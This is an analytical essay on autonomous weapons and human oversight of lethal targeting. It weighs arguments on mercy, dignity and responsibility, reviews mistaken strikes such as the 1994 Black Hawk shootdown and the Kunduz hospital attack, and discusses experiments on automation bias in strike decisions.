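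A critic can answer Heller by proposing that the human who makes the final check should only be able to stop attacks. Staff or software would first have to establish that the target is lawful, to the same standard they would apply if there were no final check. An angry observer might then fail to show mercy, but could not cause an additional death. This is a better reply than an appeal to human decency, though it depends on everyone else keeping to the standard. If analysts start passing on doubtful targets because they expect the observer to catch mistakes, people will die when an angry observer lets those attacks proceed. Observers may also spare people unevenly, favouring those who look like their own relatives. And their mercy may endanger others, since the man Orwell spared could have shot one of Orwell's comrades the next day.

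It is also unclear how much distance reduces people's willingness to show mercy. Heller cites studies in which drone operators had far lower rates of post-traumatic stress than soldiers in close combat, and quotes one operator who told the military writer Peter W. Singer that remote fighting was like a video game. But another study that Heller cites found fewer psychiatric symptoms among pilots of crewed aircraft than among drone operators, who usually see more of the people they kill, and yet another found no relevant difference. Psychiatric symptoms are also a poor measure of willingness to show mercy. At most, the studies leave open the possibility that watching by video affects people somewhat, though less than being there.

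Of the three arguments, this one comes closest to justifying a literal "eyes on target" requirement, although an analyst who has listened to a man's calls home for weeks may be just as reluctant to kill him as someone watching him. The view must also be good, because a warm shape on a thermal camera doesn't reveal details such as a cigarette. The argument has little relevance beyond attacks on people, since mercy doesn't apply to an incoming missile, and someone watching a tank can't see the crew unless they climb out.

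Restraint can also mean the reluctance of governments to go to war. Heller thinks the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that they make it easier for democracies to start wars, by reducing casualties. In *The machines must not choose who dies*, Owuamanam (2026) has a similar worry about weapons that kill without risking any soldier on the owner's side. Requiring a human to see the target would do little about this, because a drone crew watching its target from another continent isn't at risk either. Heller therefore sees this as an objection to modern warfare in general.

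### Dignity

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who served as the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote that a machine "without morality or mortality" cannot do justice to the decision to use force. He believed this was true even if the machine was more accurate than a person, and he wanted a human to decide afresh each time. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argued in 2012 that people have a duty not to let an automated process start using lethal force unless a human has judged the force legitimate in that particular case. The ICRC (2022) shares the concern that autonomous weapons in effect substitute sensor, software and machine processes for human decisions about life and death.

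Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Every person has a worth that an attacker must respect, even when killing that person is lawful.
2. Respecting it requires a human to recognise the target as a person and decide whether this person should die.
3. When an autonomous weapon fires on a sensor match, the machine cannot do this and no human has done it.
4. So the killing wrongs the victim, however accurate and lawful it is.

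The moral argument applies even to autonomous weapons that make no mistakes, so better technology would not resolve it. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, whom Heller quotes, says one could oppose even a perfect "Killer Robot" that fully complied with the law.

Heller replies that a human, not the weapon, decides to kill. The weapon carries out targeting rules that people wrote, so whoever determined what kinds of people and objects it would attack made that decision.

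The ICRC put its case more carefully in a 2018 report on ethics, which Heller discusses. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon may intend to destroy armoured vehicles that fit a technical signature, within a set area and over the next few hours, without intending to destroy a particular vehicle at a particular place and time. The intention is therefore general and arguably does not extend to each attack.

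This version of the argument avoids the charge of treating machines as people, but it also applies to many older weapons. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, seeks out any submarine within its range. In barrage fire, gunners fill an area with shells instead of aiming at specific people. The crew of a B-52 at 25,000 feet knows no more about the individuals below than someone launching an autonomous weapon does. Heller argues that if killing people as faceless objects violates their dignity, armies have violated it for decades with little ethical objection.

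A critic could accept this and also condemn the bombing. That position is consistent, but the argument then applies to most of modern war, not just to autonomous weapons.

A narrower reply is that gunners fire at a place because of what they believe about who is there, while a weapon with a target profile for people sorts individuals. It attacks one man because the thing in his hands resembles a rifle and passes over his neighbour. Perhaps this sorting is what reduces a person to a data point. The distinction seems real, but it does not separate humans from machines very neatly. In "signature strikes", American drone operators have killed men whose behaviour matched a pattern associated with terrorism, without knowing who they were. People did the sorting, some of them while watching live video, and it's hard to see how the men they killed received more respect than men killed by an autonomous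 weapon would.

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher who has defended a version of the dignity argument, concedes part of Heller's point. He writes that if a bombardier can have some moral relationship with soldiers thousands of feet below, an officer who orders the launch of an autonomous weapon may be able to as well.

Some critics appeal instead to the victim's experience. Ozlem Ulgen cites evidence from Yemen that people suffer greater psychological harm when targeted by drones than by soldiers. Heller points out that those drones had human operators, and that someone under bombardment usually cannot tell whether a person or a program chose the target. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh suggests that a human killer might even be worse, because the victim knows that the killer could show pity and won't. These points count against Ulgen's argument but not against Heyns's, since people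 can be wronged without ever finding out.

Heller admits that no evidence can refute someone who thinks that avoiding this kind of disrespect matters more than avoiding mistaken deaths. By his account, most critics who argue on principle say it is morally irrelevant whether autonomous weapons could obey the law as well as soldiers, or better. Others are more pragmatic and treat dignity as one consideration to weigh against others. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, who object to autonomous weapons on moral grounds, allow that cutting civilian deaths in a war from 10,000 to 1,000 might well override their objection.

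The dignity argument requires a human decision about the particular person, and seeing that person is neither necessary nor sufficient for making one. An analyst who has studied a commander for months through intercepted calls might give more thought to his death than an operator who sees him on a screen for four seconds. Owuamanam, a Jesuit who has done humanitarian work in Nigeria, appears to want more than such a decision. He objects that whoever authorises an autonomous weapon never has to "look the killing in the eye", and that nobody has the death on their conscience at the moment it happens. Taken literally, this objection would rule out most artillery, but his proposal is narrower. He would ban autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects, and strictly regulate the rest.

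### Banning autonomous weapons aimed at people

The ICRC had already taken a similar position. In a speech it published, Peter Maurer, then its president, recommended ruling out the use of autonomous weapons against human beings. His ethical reason was to safeguard humanity, and his legal reason was to protect civilians and soldiers who are out of the fight.

On 20 November 2026, the ICRC (2026) regretted that governments meeting in Geneva had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog on 3 December, argued for returning to a specific ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people. Its central moral claim is that machines should not decide who lives or dies.

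Heller's objection applies to that claim, because on his view the people who write the targeting rules make the decision. But a ban could rest on other grounds. In a March paper, the ICRC (2026) argued that it is especially difficult to attack people lawfully with generalised target profiles, because a person's legal status and protection can change quickly before a strike. A soldier who drops his rifle and raises his hands gains legal protection within a second or two, whereas a tank usually remains a lawful target unless its crew surrenders or abandons it. This argument is probably a firmer basis for the ban than dignity, since it holds even if a human counts as having made the decision. Unlike the dignity argument, though, it would no longer apply to a machine that reliably recognised surrender.

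The dignity argument doesn't fit well with a distinction between weapons aimed at people and weapons aimed at objects. The deaths of three crew members inside a tank matter as much as those of three infantrymen beside it. If killing the infantrymen on the basis of a sensor match is disrespectful, it is hard to see why killing the crew that way would be acceptable because they are behind armour. The ICRC's 2018 report recognised this difficulty and suggested that ethical concerns might preclude weapons aimed at people and could even limit those aimed at objects, depending on the danger to human life. *Targeting people* (2019), a briefing note by the British disarmament group Article 36, likewise argues for a ban on targeting people but stresses that a ban would not be enough by itself.

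The dignity argument does not apply to an incoming missile with nobody aboard, but it does apply to a crewed bomber or a lorry with a driver and a rocket launcher. Someone who wants to exempt all vehicles therefore needs a practical reason, such as that vehicles are relatively easy to recognise.

### Responsibility

In a 2007 article, *Killer Robots*, Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly answer for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon did. Veluwenkamp, a philosopher in Delft, gives the general problem its usual name, a "responsibility gap", where people are less responsible for an outcome because they have given up control to an autonomous system. Sparrow's argument goes by elimination:

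1. It is wrong to fight in a way that leaves nobody who can justly be held responsible for the deaths.
2. If an autonomous weapon wrongly kills someone, the candidates are its designers, the officer who ordered its use and the machine itself.
3. The designers may have warned that it would sometimes choose badly, and they don't control what it chooses once it is in use. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.
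4. The officer did not choose the target and could not predict the choice.
5. Nobody can punish a machine, because it cannot suffer.
6. So it is wrong to use such weapons.

The fourth step has drawn the most criticism. Wood (2026) argues in *Ethics and Information Technology* that people can keep both control and responsibility by setting limits before launch. Those who deploy the weapon choose where and when it operates, what it carries and which sensor readings count as a target. If they do this well, Wood argues, the weapon carries out their will even when nobody can recall it.

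Wood's example is an anti-tank weapon that recognises tanks by radar, sound and ground vibration. It can distinguish a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. An officer who knows this can keep it away from building sites, or use it over farmland only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. An officer who instead sends it to a building site at noon is responsible if it kills a bulldozer driver.

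*Meaningful human control*, the standard that many critics propose for human involvement in attacks, has no agreed definition, and some versions are stricter than Wood's. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for it. A system must respond to the moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, which they call tracking. Its behaviour must also be traceable to a person with a proper moral understanding of what it does. They conclude that autonomous weapons fail the tracking condition.

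Wood answers with the example of an office thermostat. Suppose its owner can set the temperature only in the morning and forgets that a colleague with a medical condition is coming. The colleague sits in a cold room and falls ill. The thermostat couldn't respond to the reason for a warmer room, but it was still under its owner's control, and the owner is at fault for forgetting. Similarly, someone who fires a rifle blindly into the air doesn't control where each bullet lands, but is still responsible for firing it.

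These examples show that a person can be responsible without controlling every result. They give less support for holding someone responsible when everyone has been careful. Suppose an officer checks that no farmer works in certain fields after dark, then launches the anti-tank weapon over them at night, and it destroys a tractor whose driver was out looking for a lost animal. Blaming the officer seems unfair because he or she took reasonable precautions, and to that extent Sparrow is right.

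But the same thing can happen with artillery. A battery may shell an empty road after a proper check, just as a family turns onto it. Most people would call that a terrible accident without concluding that artillery is immoral. Sparrow's first premise is too strong if it means that somebody must be to blame for every wrongful death. It is more plausible if it means that somebody must answer for the decision to use the weapon, by explaining what they knew and accepting punishment if they were careless. A human can do that without observing the target. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) similarly proposes "advance control directives" to keep people morally and legally responsible for autonomous weapons.

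Wood and Sparrow disagree less than they seem to. Wood assumes that the people using these weapons act in good faith, and he excludes systems that keep learning after launch because humans would no longer have ultimate control over the program. Sparrow was mainly worried about machines that make choices based on their own experience, in ways nobody can predict. An officer who released one could limit where and for how long it operated, but would have little idea what it might attack within those limits. For that kind of weapon, Sparrow's fourth step still looks sound. Heller goes further than Wood, arguing that critics greatly overstate gaps in accountability and that criminal law treats human soldiers and autonomous weapons much the same.

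Real cases are starting to test these positions. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two combatants in a field near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, about two years earlier. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said AI identified the targets, and added, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Castellanos-Jankiewicz sees such attacks as a sign that the law needs rules that reach beyond individual human intent. Yet Kokhanovskyy's remark describes people who knew what would happen in the area they had selected. If a civilian had been in that field, whoever selected it would have been an obvious person to hold responsible.

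Castellanos-Jankiewicz also reports that autonomous weapons killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. That case may be harder to prosecute. If the attackers intended to hit a military target and the weapon selected the civilians, nobody may have intended their deaths, and a prosecutor would have to show that launching such a weapon there was reckless. Proving this could require knowing how often the weapon made similar errors in testing, which its designers might know and the launch crew might not. Part of the gap in responsibility would then come from missing information, and armed forces could reduce it by giving test results to the people who launch the weapons.

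Unlike the other two arguments, the argument from responsibility applies to every kind of target. Somebody has to answer for an air-defence system that mistakes an airliner for a missile, or for a drone that mistakes an ambulance for an army lorry. This argument supports a decision by a person with enough knowledge and authority to be accountable, and that decision can come before launch.

Adding a final human check doesn't guarantee that someone can fairly be held responsible. Horowitz and Scharre describe an operator who fires whenever a light bulb comes on. Blaming that operator for the deaths would be unfair, and it would help the people who built the system avoid blame. It is fairer to hold an operator with a live picture responsible, but only if the picture could have revealed the mistake and there was time to notice it.

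## What a human looking at the target can and cannot detect

Someone making a final check has a chance of catching a mistaken attack only if the scene looks different from how it would look if the attackers were right. Some mistakes would be obvious to anyone with a clear view and a few seconds to look. Others can't be seen until after the weapon has landed, and looking longer beforehand won't reveal them.

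| Error | What a look could show | What else might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | A bus where the launcher should be, if the two differ enough from that distance | A check of the coordinates, or a friend-or-foe signal |
| Civilians entering the area | People or vehicles arriving in the open | A second sensor watching the approaches |
| Surrender | Raised hands or a dropped weapon | A radio call |
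| Changed scene | An empty site, or a market where there was none | A recent report from someone nearby |
| A person's status | Often nothing, since fighters without uniforms look like farmers | Local people, or long surveillance |
| People inside a building or closed car | Nothing until they come out | Records of who lives or works there |
| False or outdated intelligence | Nothing, if the building stands where the report put it | The original source, or a list of protected sites |
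| A mistaken belief that all the observers share | Details that don't fit, which the observers may explain away | Someone who hasn't heard the theory |

Whether an error is visible also depends on who is looking. A 2018 study by Larry Lewis for CNA, an American organisation that analyses military operations, describes an American sniper team in Afghanistan in February 2010. A few minutes after a bomb and gunfire had hit an Afghan army vehicle, the snipers saw someone in a ditch with what looked like a weapon. He climbed out still holding the object, and they killed him. Afghan police with the snipers then realised that he was a local farmer. The snipers could see him well enough to shoot him but could not tell who he was, and nobody used the police's local knowledge in time.

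### What limits the view

Drone video is often worse than people imagine. In February 2010, a Predator drone followed a convoy in the Afghan province of Uruzgan before helicopters attacked it. The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error* reports that the images were fuzzy despite the Predator's advanced cameras. A crew can zoom in for more detail, but then it sees less of the surroundings. A picture close enough to show whether a man is carrying a rifle may leave out children across the road.

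An overhead camera can't show people under a roof, and a wall or a tree can hide someone standing outdoors. After an American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, one witness said the civilians had been "masked in the courtyard", according to the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*. Video sent by satellite also reaches a distant crew slightly late, and the missile takes time to arrive, so a person can walk into the blast area in the meantime.

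Observers also get tired. U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM releases investigation into airstrike on Doctors Without Borders trauma center* (2016) lists fatigue and a high tempo of operations among the factors behind the 2015 attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan.

Better cameras would help least with errors caused by what observers expect to see. On 28 March 2003, two American A-10 pilots near Basra, in southern Iraq, spotted a convoy with orange objects on the vehicles. They correctly suspected that these were panels that coalition forces displayed to avoid being shot at by their own side, so they asked their controller whether any friendly vehicles were nearby. The controller wrongly said there were none, which persuaded them that the objects were something else. CNA reports that they decided the objects were rockets, the kind of target they expected to find. Their attack killed one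 British soldier and wounded four.

### Black Hawks mistaken for Iraqi helicopters

On 14 April 1994, the pilots of two American F-15 fighters looked at two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq before shooting them down, killing all 26 people aboard. *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by GAO, the investigative agency of the US Congress, reconstructs what happened.

The fighters were searching a no-fly zone for hostile aircraft when their radar picked up two slow contacts. The pilots queried them electronically but got no consistent friendly reply. Their rules required them to identify the contacts by eye, so each pilot flew past once. The lead pilot told GAO that he looked for three to four seconds, and his wingman said he looked for two to three.

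The lead pilot mistook the Black Hawks for Hinds, a type of helicopter that Iraq flew. The Black Hawks had fuel tanks mounted on wings, roughly where a Hind carries weapons. He saw no Iraqi flag and no hostile behaviour, but he assumed the helicopters were Iraqi because they were in the middle of Iraq. When he asked his wingman to confirm, the wingman answered "Tally two". The wingman later said he meant only that he could see two helicopters. Air Force investigators thought the lead pilot could reasonably have heard the reply as agreement that they were Hinds.

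A better look would probably have exposed this error. The investigators found that the pilots had flown past at speeds, heights and distances from which they were unlikely to make out the markings. The wingman told GAO, "We should have taken another pass", and the pilots had time for one. The helicopters threatened nobody, and the mission director thought the fighters could have returned to Turkish airspace, refuelled and still caught the helicopters before they left the zone.

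The easiest correction, however, would have come from the crew of the AWACS, the radar aircraft that controlled the fighters. The crew knew that Black Hawks had entered the area, and the aircraft's consoles had received friendly identification signals from them, including for two unbroken minutes shortly before the shootdown. The F-15 pilots reported their unknown contacts twice, but nobody on the AWACS mentioned the Black Hawks. Afterwards, commanders put the helicopters' flight times on the daily schedule, gave them radios that could reach the fighters, and painted white stripes on their rotor blades. The stripes make the helicopters easier to identify by sight, while the schedule and radios would help even a pilot who couldn't see them.

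An attack on the wrong building can be harder for a pilot to detect. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an article on how much human control such weapons need, contrasts the Black Hawk case with the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The planners of that attack had located their target at the wrong building, although there should have been relatively little uncertainty because the intended target was known and could not move. A pilot who looked down would have seen the building the planners had chosen, and so might not have noticed the mistake.

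### A convoy in Uruzgan

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, an American special forces team waiting to search a village in Uruzgan received intelligence that enemy fighters were about to attack. A Predator crew in Nevada saw two SUVs driving towards the team and assumed they were hostile. A pickup truck later joined them. The crew watched the vehicles for about three and a half hours before helicopters destroyed them. In that time the vehicles changed direction several times, stopped so that the passengers could pray, and moved off to about 12 kilometres from the troops.

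All the passengers were civilians. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)* describes men hoping to find work in Iran, students going back to university, shopkeepers buying stock, and families on their way to medical appointments. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reported up to 23 dead and 12 injured.

According to CTV News' *U.S. drone crew blamed in Afghan civilian deaths*, a spokesman for US forces said the drone crew could see only a handful of people, in the back of the pickup, because the others were in closed cars. He criticised the crew for not reporting "the ambiguity of what they were seeing". The crew could have told the ground commander that it had no way of knowing who was inside the cars.

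Some of the warning signs were visible. A separate team of analysts in Florida, examining the same video, reported children. The analysts had no direct link to the troops, so the drone crew relayed their reports, often in more aggressive terms. The Week reports that the drone's pilot passed on the report of children as "a possible rifle and two possible children near the SUV". According to CNA, the ground force did not know that the analysts had reported children at all. The accounts differ on how much got through, but in both, the warning was weakened or lost before it reached the people deciding whether to fire.

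The crew also took intercepted phone calls as independent confirmation. The calls, which other intelligence staff had intercepted, suggested that a Taliban unit was gathering for an attack. The crew assumed that the callers were in the convoy, though neither the calls nor the video showed this.

The rule requiring positive identification (PID) seems to have encouraged people to look for evidence that would satisfy it. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* quotes the air controller with the troops: "We really need PID to start dropping". The official investigation found that the Predator crew "ignored or downplayed" information suggesting the convoy was anything but an attacking force, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010).

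The attackers could have corrected the mistake by letting the analysts talk directly to the ground commander, or by waiting. The convoy was moving away, so a delay would have done little harm. The helicopter pilots stopped firing only after the first missiles had hit, when they saw people in brightly coloured clothes running from the vehicles and recognised that they were probably women.

### The hospital in Kunduz

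On 3 October 2015, the crew of an American AC-130 gunship watched a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) and the people around it for 68 minutes, then fired on the hospital for about half an hour. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) counted 30 dead, while MSF counts 42, including 14 of its staff.

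The Taliban had just captured much of Kunduz, and Afghan troops wanted to clear a government compound. The gunship had taken off 69 minutes early, without its usual briefing, and had lost one of its main communications systems on the way. After avoiding a missile threat, it was flying where its sensors were less accurate. When the crew entered the target's coordinates, the camera pointed at an empty field. They searched nearby and found a large compound about 300 metres to the south, which was the hospital.

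The navigator asked the air controller on the ground whether the compound was the target. The controller asked his commander, who asked the Afghans, and the answer came back in 15 seconds that it was. Neither the controller nor his commander could see the compound. The crew had described it but had not read out its coordinates.

The crew saw nine people walking about, and one crew member said he couldn't tell whether they were carrying anything. When the navigator reported nine adult men, the controller, who had never seen the compound, replied that the Taliban held it, so the men were hostile. The crew had not observed any hostile acts.

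The crew then came close to discovering the mistake. When the aircraft was directly over the city, a sensor operator entered the coordinates again, and the camera showed the real target, a different compound that he thought looked like a prison. The navigator asked for a better description, and the controller said that the target had an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate on its north side. The hospital fitted this well enough, so the crew turned its sensors back to it. Later, the crew asked whether it should hit the T-shaped building. The controller said yes, again relying on what the Afghans had told him.

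The crew could see the shape of the building and the people outside, but could not tell that it was a hospital. According to U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, the building had no internationally recognised medical symbol that the crew could readily see at night. Checking the coordinates would have revealed the error, because MSF had given the hospital's correct location to several American officials and the hospital was on the military's no-strike list. However, the crew did not have ready access to the list in the air.

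The crew had doubts. One of them complained that the controller was "being very vague", and they asked for clarification several times. A critic of automated targeting could reasonably point out that people hope a human in the loop will ask such questions. But the people answering could not see the target and shared the crew's false belief, so their answers made the crew more confident without giving it better evidence.

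Stopping the attack also depended on people elsewhere. Hospital staff and others began contacting American commands at 2:19 a.m., eleven minutes after the first shots. The commands took almost twenty minutes to work out which aircraft was firing and what it was hitting. The military later began loading the no-strike list onto aircraft before take-off.

### Eight hours behind a car in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a drone crew fired a missile at a car in Kabul and killed three men and seven children. Three days earlier, an attack at the airport had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans, and intelligence indicated that another was imminent. The driver, Zamarai Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. NationofChange's *Pentagon doc reveals US lied about Afghan civilians killed* (2023) reports that observers mistook water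 containers he was carrying for explosives.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a public summary of a classified report by the Air Force's inspector general, found that the strike was based mainly on intelligence and on the movements of the car and its occupants over eight hours. It attributed the civilian casualties to errors in carrying out the strike, breakdowns in communication, and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs.

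Eight hours of video may have made that bias worse. A man who drives around a city, stops at buildings and loads containers could be a bomber with accomplices or an aid worker doing his job. If observers start with the bomber theory, each stop can seem to support it. More video of this kind makes them more confident without helping them decide between the two explanations.

The inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, thought the process had probably broken down when people linked the intelligence to a particular house and car, Janes reports. He saw no reason to doubt the intelligence itself. People could have corrected the mistake only by asking what connected this car to the intelligence and whether an innocent driver could have done the same things, not by studying the car more closely.

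According to WebJosh's *Video footage showed at least 1 child near site*, surveillance video showed at least one child in the area about two minutes before the launch. Inspector General Said considered the child easy to miss in real time. Someone assigned only to look for civilians, and told nothing about the suspected bomb, might have had a better chance of noticing the child. Among other things, Said recommended reviewing how crews check for civilians before a strike.

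The military had some indication of its mistake within minutes, when analysts reported possible civilian deaths. Within three hours, they had concluded that at least three children were dead. These details come from a Central Command investigation, parts of which the New York Times obtained by suing. The investigation was never completed, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023).

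### Reading intent and context

Ramos, the former Ranger platoon leader, uses his own mistake to argue for human judgment. Twenty hours into the firefight in Afghanistan in 2009, after his men had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was following the patrol and closing in. His snipers, using powerful scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

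All of Ramos's sources agreed, but they may not have been independent. Soldiers who have just heard that the enemy is closing in tend to see enemies when something moves. Agreement between several observers is strong evidence only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake.

Ramos nevertheless thinks it would be wrong to hand such decisions to machines. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and a figure at a window might be hanging out washing or getting ready to shoot. He argues that soldiers use behaviour and setting to work out what such people intend. A machine compares pixels with patterns it has learned, and he thinks more data and computing power will not turn that into judgment. He objects to autonomous weapons in close combat on land, but accepts that they may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them.

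Soldiers do infer intent from what they see, but many make mistakes in doing so. In May 2011, American soldiers at an observation post in Kunar province, Afghanistan, saw four people on a nearby ridge who seemed to be digging and moving rocks. The post had been attacked every day for a week, and some earlier attacks had come from near that spot. None of the four wore the headscarves that local women usually wear, so the soldiers took them for men. One seemed to have a weapon slung across his back. The commander approved an attack in self-defence. According to CNA, the people on the ridge were girls cutting grass for their animals with metal sickles, and they had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass. The attack killed one girl and wounded four, aged between 6 and 17.

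The soldiers in Kunar used context as Ramos describes. They considered the place, the recent attacks, the clothing and the behaviour, and each misled them. A program that matched shapes might have made the same mistake about the sickle, though an expectation of attack wouldn't have influenced it unless its designers had built one in. Someone from a nearby village might have guessed at once what the girls were doing. The right context helps, but soldiers far from home often lack it.

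These examples also don't adequately support Ramos's claim that machines can never acquire this kind of judgment, since they show scenes that are ambiguous for people too. He makes a stronger case for keeping a human in the decision than for leaving machines out of it. He acknowledges that the outcome in 2009 might have been different if software had combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions. Such software would give the human a second opinion, although people can rely too heavily on its advice.

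### How often people misidentify their targets

CNA provides the most useful overall figure for how common these mistakes are. It attributes about half of all the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification, in which troops attacked civilians they believed were lawful targets. Often someone had judged that the victims posed a threat.

Collateral damage was the other common cause. CNA's example is a bomb that hits its intended target and also harms nearby civilians whom nobody had observed. In many cases of collateral damage, people don't see the victims at all, whereas in a misidentification they see the victims but misjudge them.

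Troops also misidentify their own side. During major combat in Iraq in 2003, friendly fire caused 19 of 109 American casualties, or 17 per cent. These included the pilot of a Navy jet that a Patriot air-defence battery had misclassified as a missile, so the figure includes more than errors of human eyesight.

In an earlier study, Lewis found that drone strikes in Afghanistan caused civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of strikes by crewed aircraft, even though drones can watch a target for hours with good cameras. CNA blames a complicated command structure, poor information sharing, and a belief that drones were so precise that ordinary precautions mattered less. The finding applies only to that period and setting, and drones may have had harder missions. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that watching a target for longer is enough to prevent mistakes.

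Civilian casualties from international forces in Afghanistan fell after commanders began changing their procedures in 2009. Planners gave more thought to the risks beforehand and positioned troops and snipers to reduce the need for artillery or bombs. Surveillance teams spent more time learning what normal life in an area looked like. A crew that knows women cut grass on a certain ridge each morning is less likely to mistake them for fighters. Soldiers then had fewer decisions to make under pressure, and CNA found no apparent harm to missions or increase in friendly casualties. Because commanders made several changes together, we cannot tell from the figures how much each one helped.

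Lewis concludes that governments should concentrate on preventing mistaken attacks by whatever means work, and should not assume that a human decision at the trigger will prevent them. The evidence supports that warning, but it doesn't show that removing the human decision would be safe, because the study did not compare similar attacks with and without it.

### Attacks that observers stopped

Judging a final check fairly requires knowing how many mistaken attacks it prevents, but there is little evidence on this. Investigations usually begin because somebody has died, so when a drone crew sees a child and holds fire, the only record may be a line in a log.

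The four cases from Iraq and Afghanistan show how observers can look at a target and miss an error, but they can't be used to estimate how often observers catch one. Suppose two armies each mistakenly plan attacks on 50 groups of civilians, and observers stop 45 of the attacks in one army and none in the other. The first army will have 5 disasters to investigate and the second will have 50, but every file will describe someone who looked at the target and missed the error. Readers can't judge the observers from these files unless they also know how many mistaken attacks were stopped.

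About a week before the Black Hawk shootdown, an officer aboard the AWACS stopped F-15 pilots in the same operation from attacking an Iraqi aircraft. The pilots thought it was inside the no-fly zone, but the officer, who overheard them preparing to attack, had determined that it was outside and also suspected a trap. He told them several times to stop, but they did not respond until he ordered them back to their patrol point or to base.

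Human supervision succeeded here, but the officer who stopped the attack was not looking at the aircraft. He knew where it was in relation to the boundary, which the pilots had got wrong. Some of the pilots later complained that the officers on the AWACS were too cautious. GAO heard about the episode from officials while reviewing the later shootdown of the Black Hawks. The original accident board had collected testimony from 137 witnesses but did not know about the order that commanders issued as a result of the episode. Without the shootdown, few people outside the operation would have heard of it.

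Most of the other recorded interventions came too late to save everyone. The helicopter crews in Uruzgan stopped after their first missiles, and the gunship in Kunduz stopped after half an hour. At Nasiriyah, Iraq, in March 2003, American A-10 aircraft attacked a company of US Marines for about 20 minutes before someone realised the Marines might be friendly. At least ten of them died. A nearby unit had called for the air support without knowing where the company was.

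Armed forces could learn more by recording each cancelled attack and the reason for it, much as airlines collect reports of near misses. They would still often not know whether the observer had been right. If a soldier spares a man because the object on his back might be a sickle, and the man walks out of sight, nobody may ever find out what the object was. An observer who cancels many attacks might therefore be saving civilians or letting fighters escape.

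The files also leave out deaths that nobody reports or the military never confirms. If a family dies inside a building everyone believed was empty, they may not appear on any video. Records of known casualties therefore probably undercount hidden errors. Records of all kinds also undercount visible errors that somebody caught in time.

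## Experiments on people who review a machine's target recommendation

People who investigate a mistaken strike rarely learn how many other mistakes an observer prevented, but experimenters can count prevented mistakes because they decide in advance which recommendations will be wrong. Recently, several research teams have given people a machine's advice about what to attack and recorded whether they followed it. The results seem to conflict. In one study, most participants changed their answer when a robot disagreed, although its advice was random. In another, Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from software than when it came from human officers.

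### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy or the other evidence warrants. It can lead people to act on wrong advice (an error of commission), for example by approving a strike on a farm lorry because software has labelled it a rocket launcher. It can also lead them to fail to act because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission). For example, an operator might not look for children in a courtyard because the software that marks civilians has marked none.

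Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, rejecting a machine's output more often than its accuracy warrants. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the crew had rejected a correct identification from the ship's combat system.

Both definitions depend on how accurate the machine is. A reviewer who rejects half of a program's recommendations isn't averse to algorithms if half of them are wrong. A study therefore can't show whether people trust a machine too much unless it records whether the machine was right as well as how often people agreed with it.

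### A robot that gave random advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, one with 135 students and one with 423 American adults online. Participants played the operator of an armed drone that visited 12 places. At each place they saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for about two-thirds of a second each. Each photograph was marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory which symbol it had carried, rated their confidence, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

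The robot told participants that it could make mistakes. It did not actually analyse the pictures, and it disagreed with each participant in half of the rounds, whether or not the participant was right. Participants did not find out during the task who had been correct.

When the robot disagreed, the students changed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases and the online adults in 67.3 per cent. The students' accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent on their first answers to 53.8 per cent after the robot disagreed, and the online adults' accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, which is worse than chance. These figures cover only the rounds in which the robot disagreed. Participants almost never changed their answer when it agreed, so their accuracy over the whole task must have fallen by roughly half as much.

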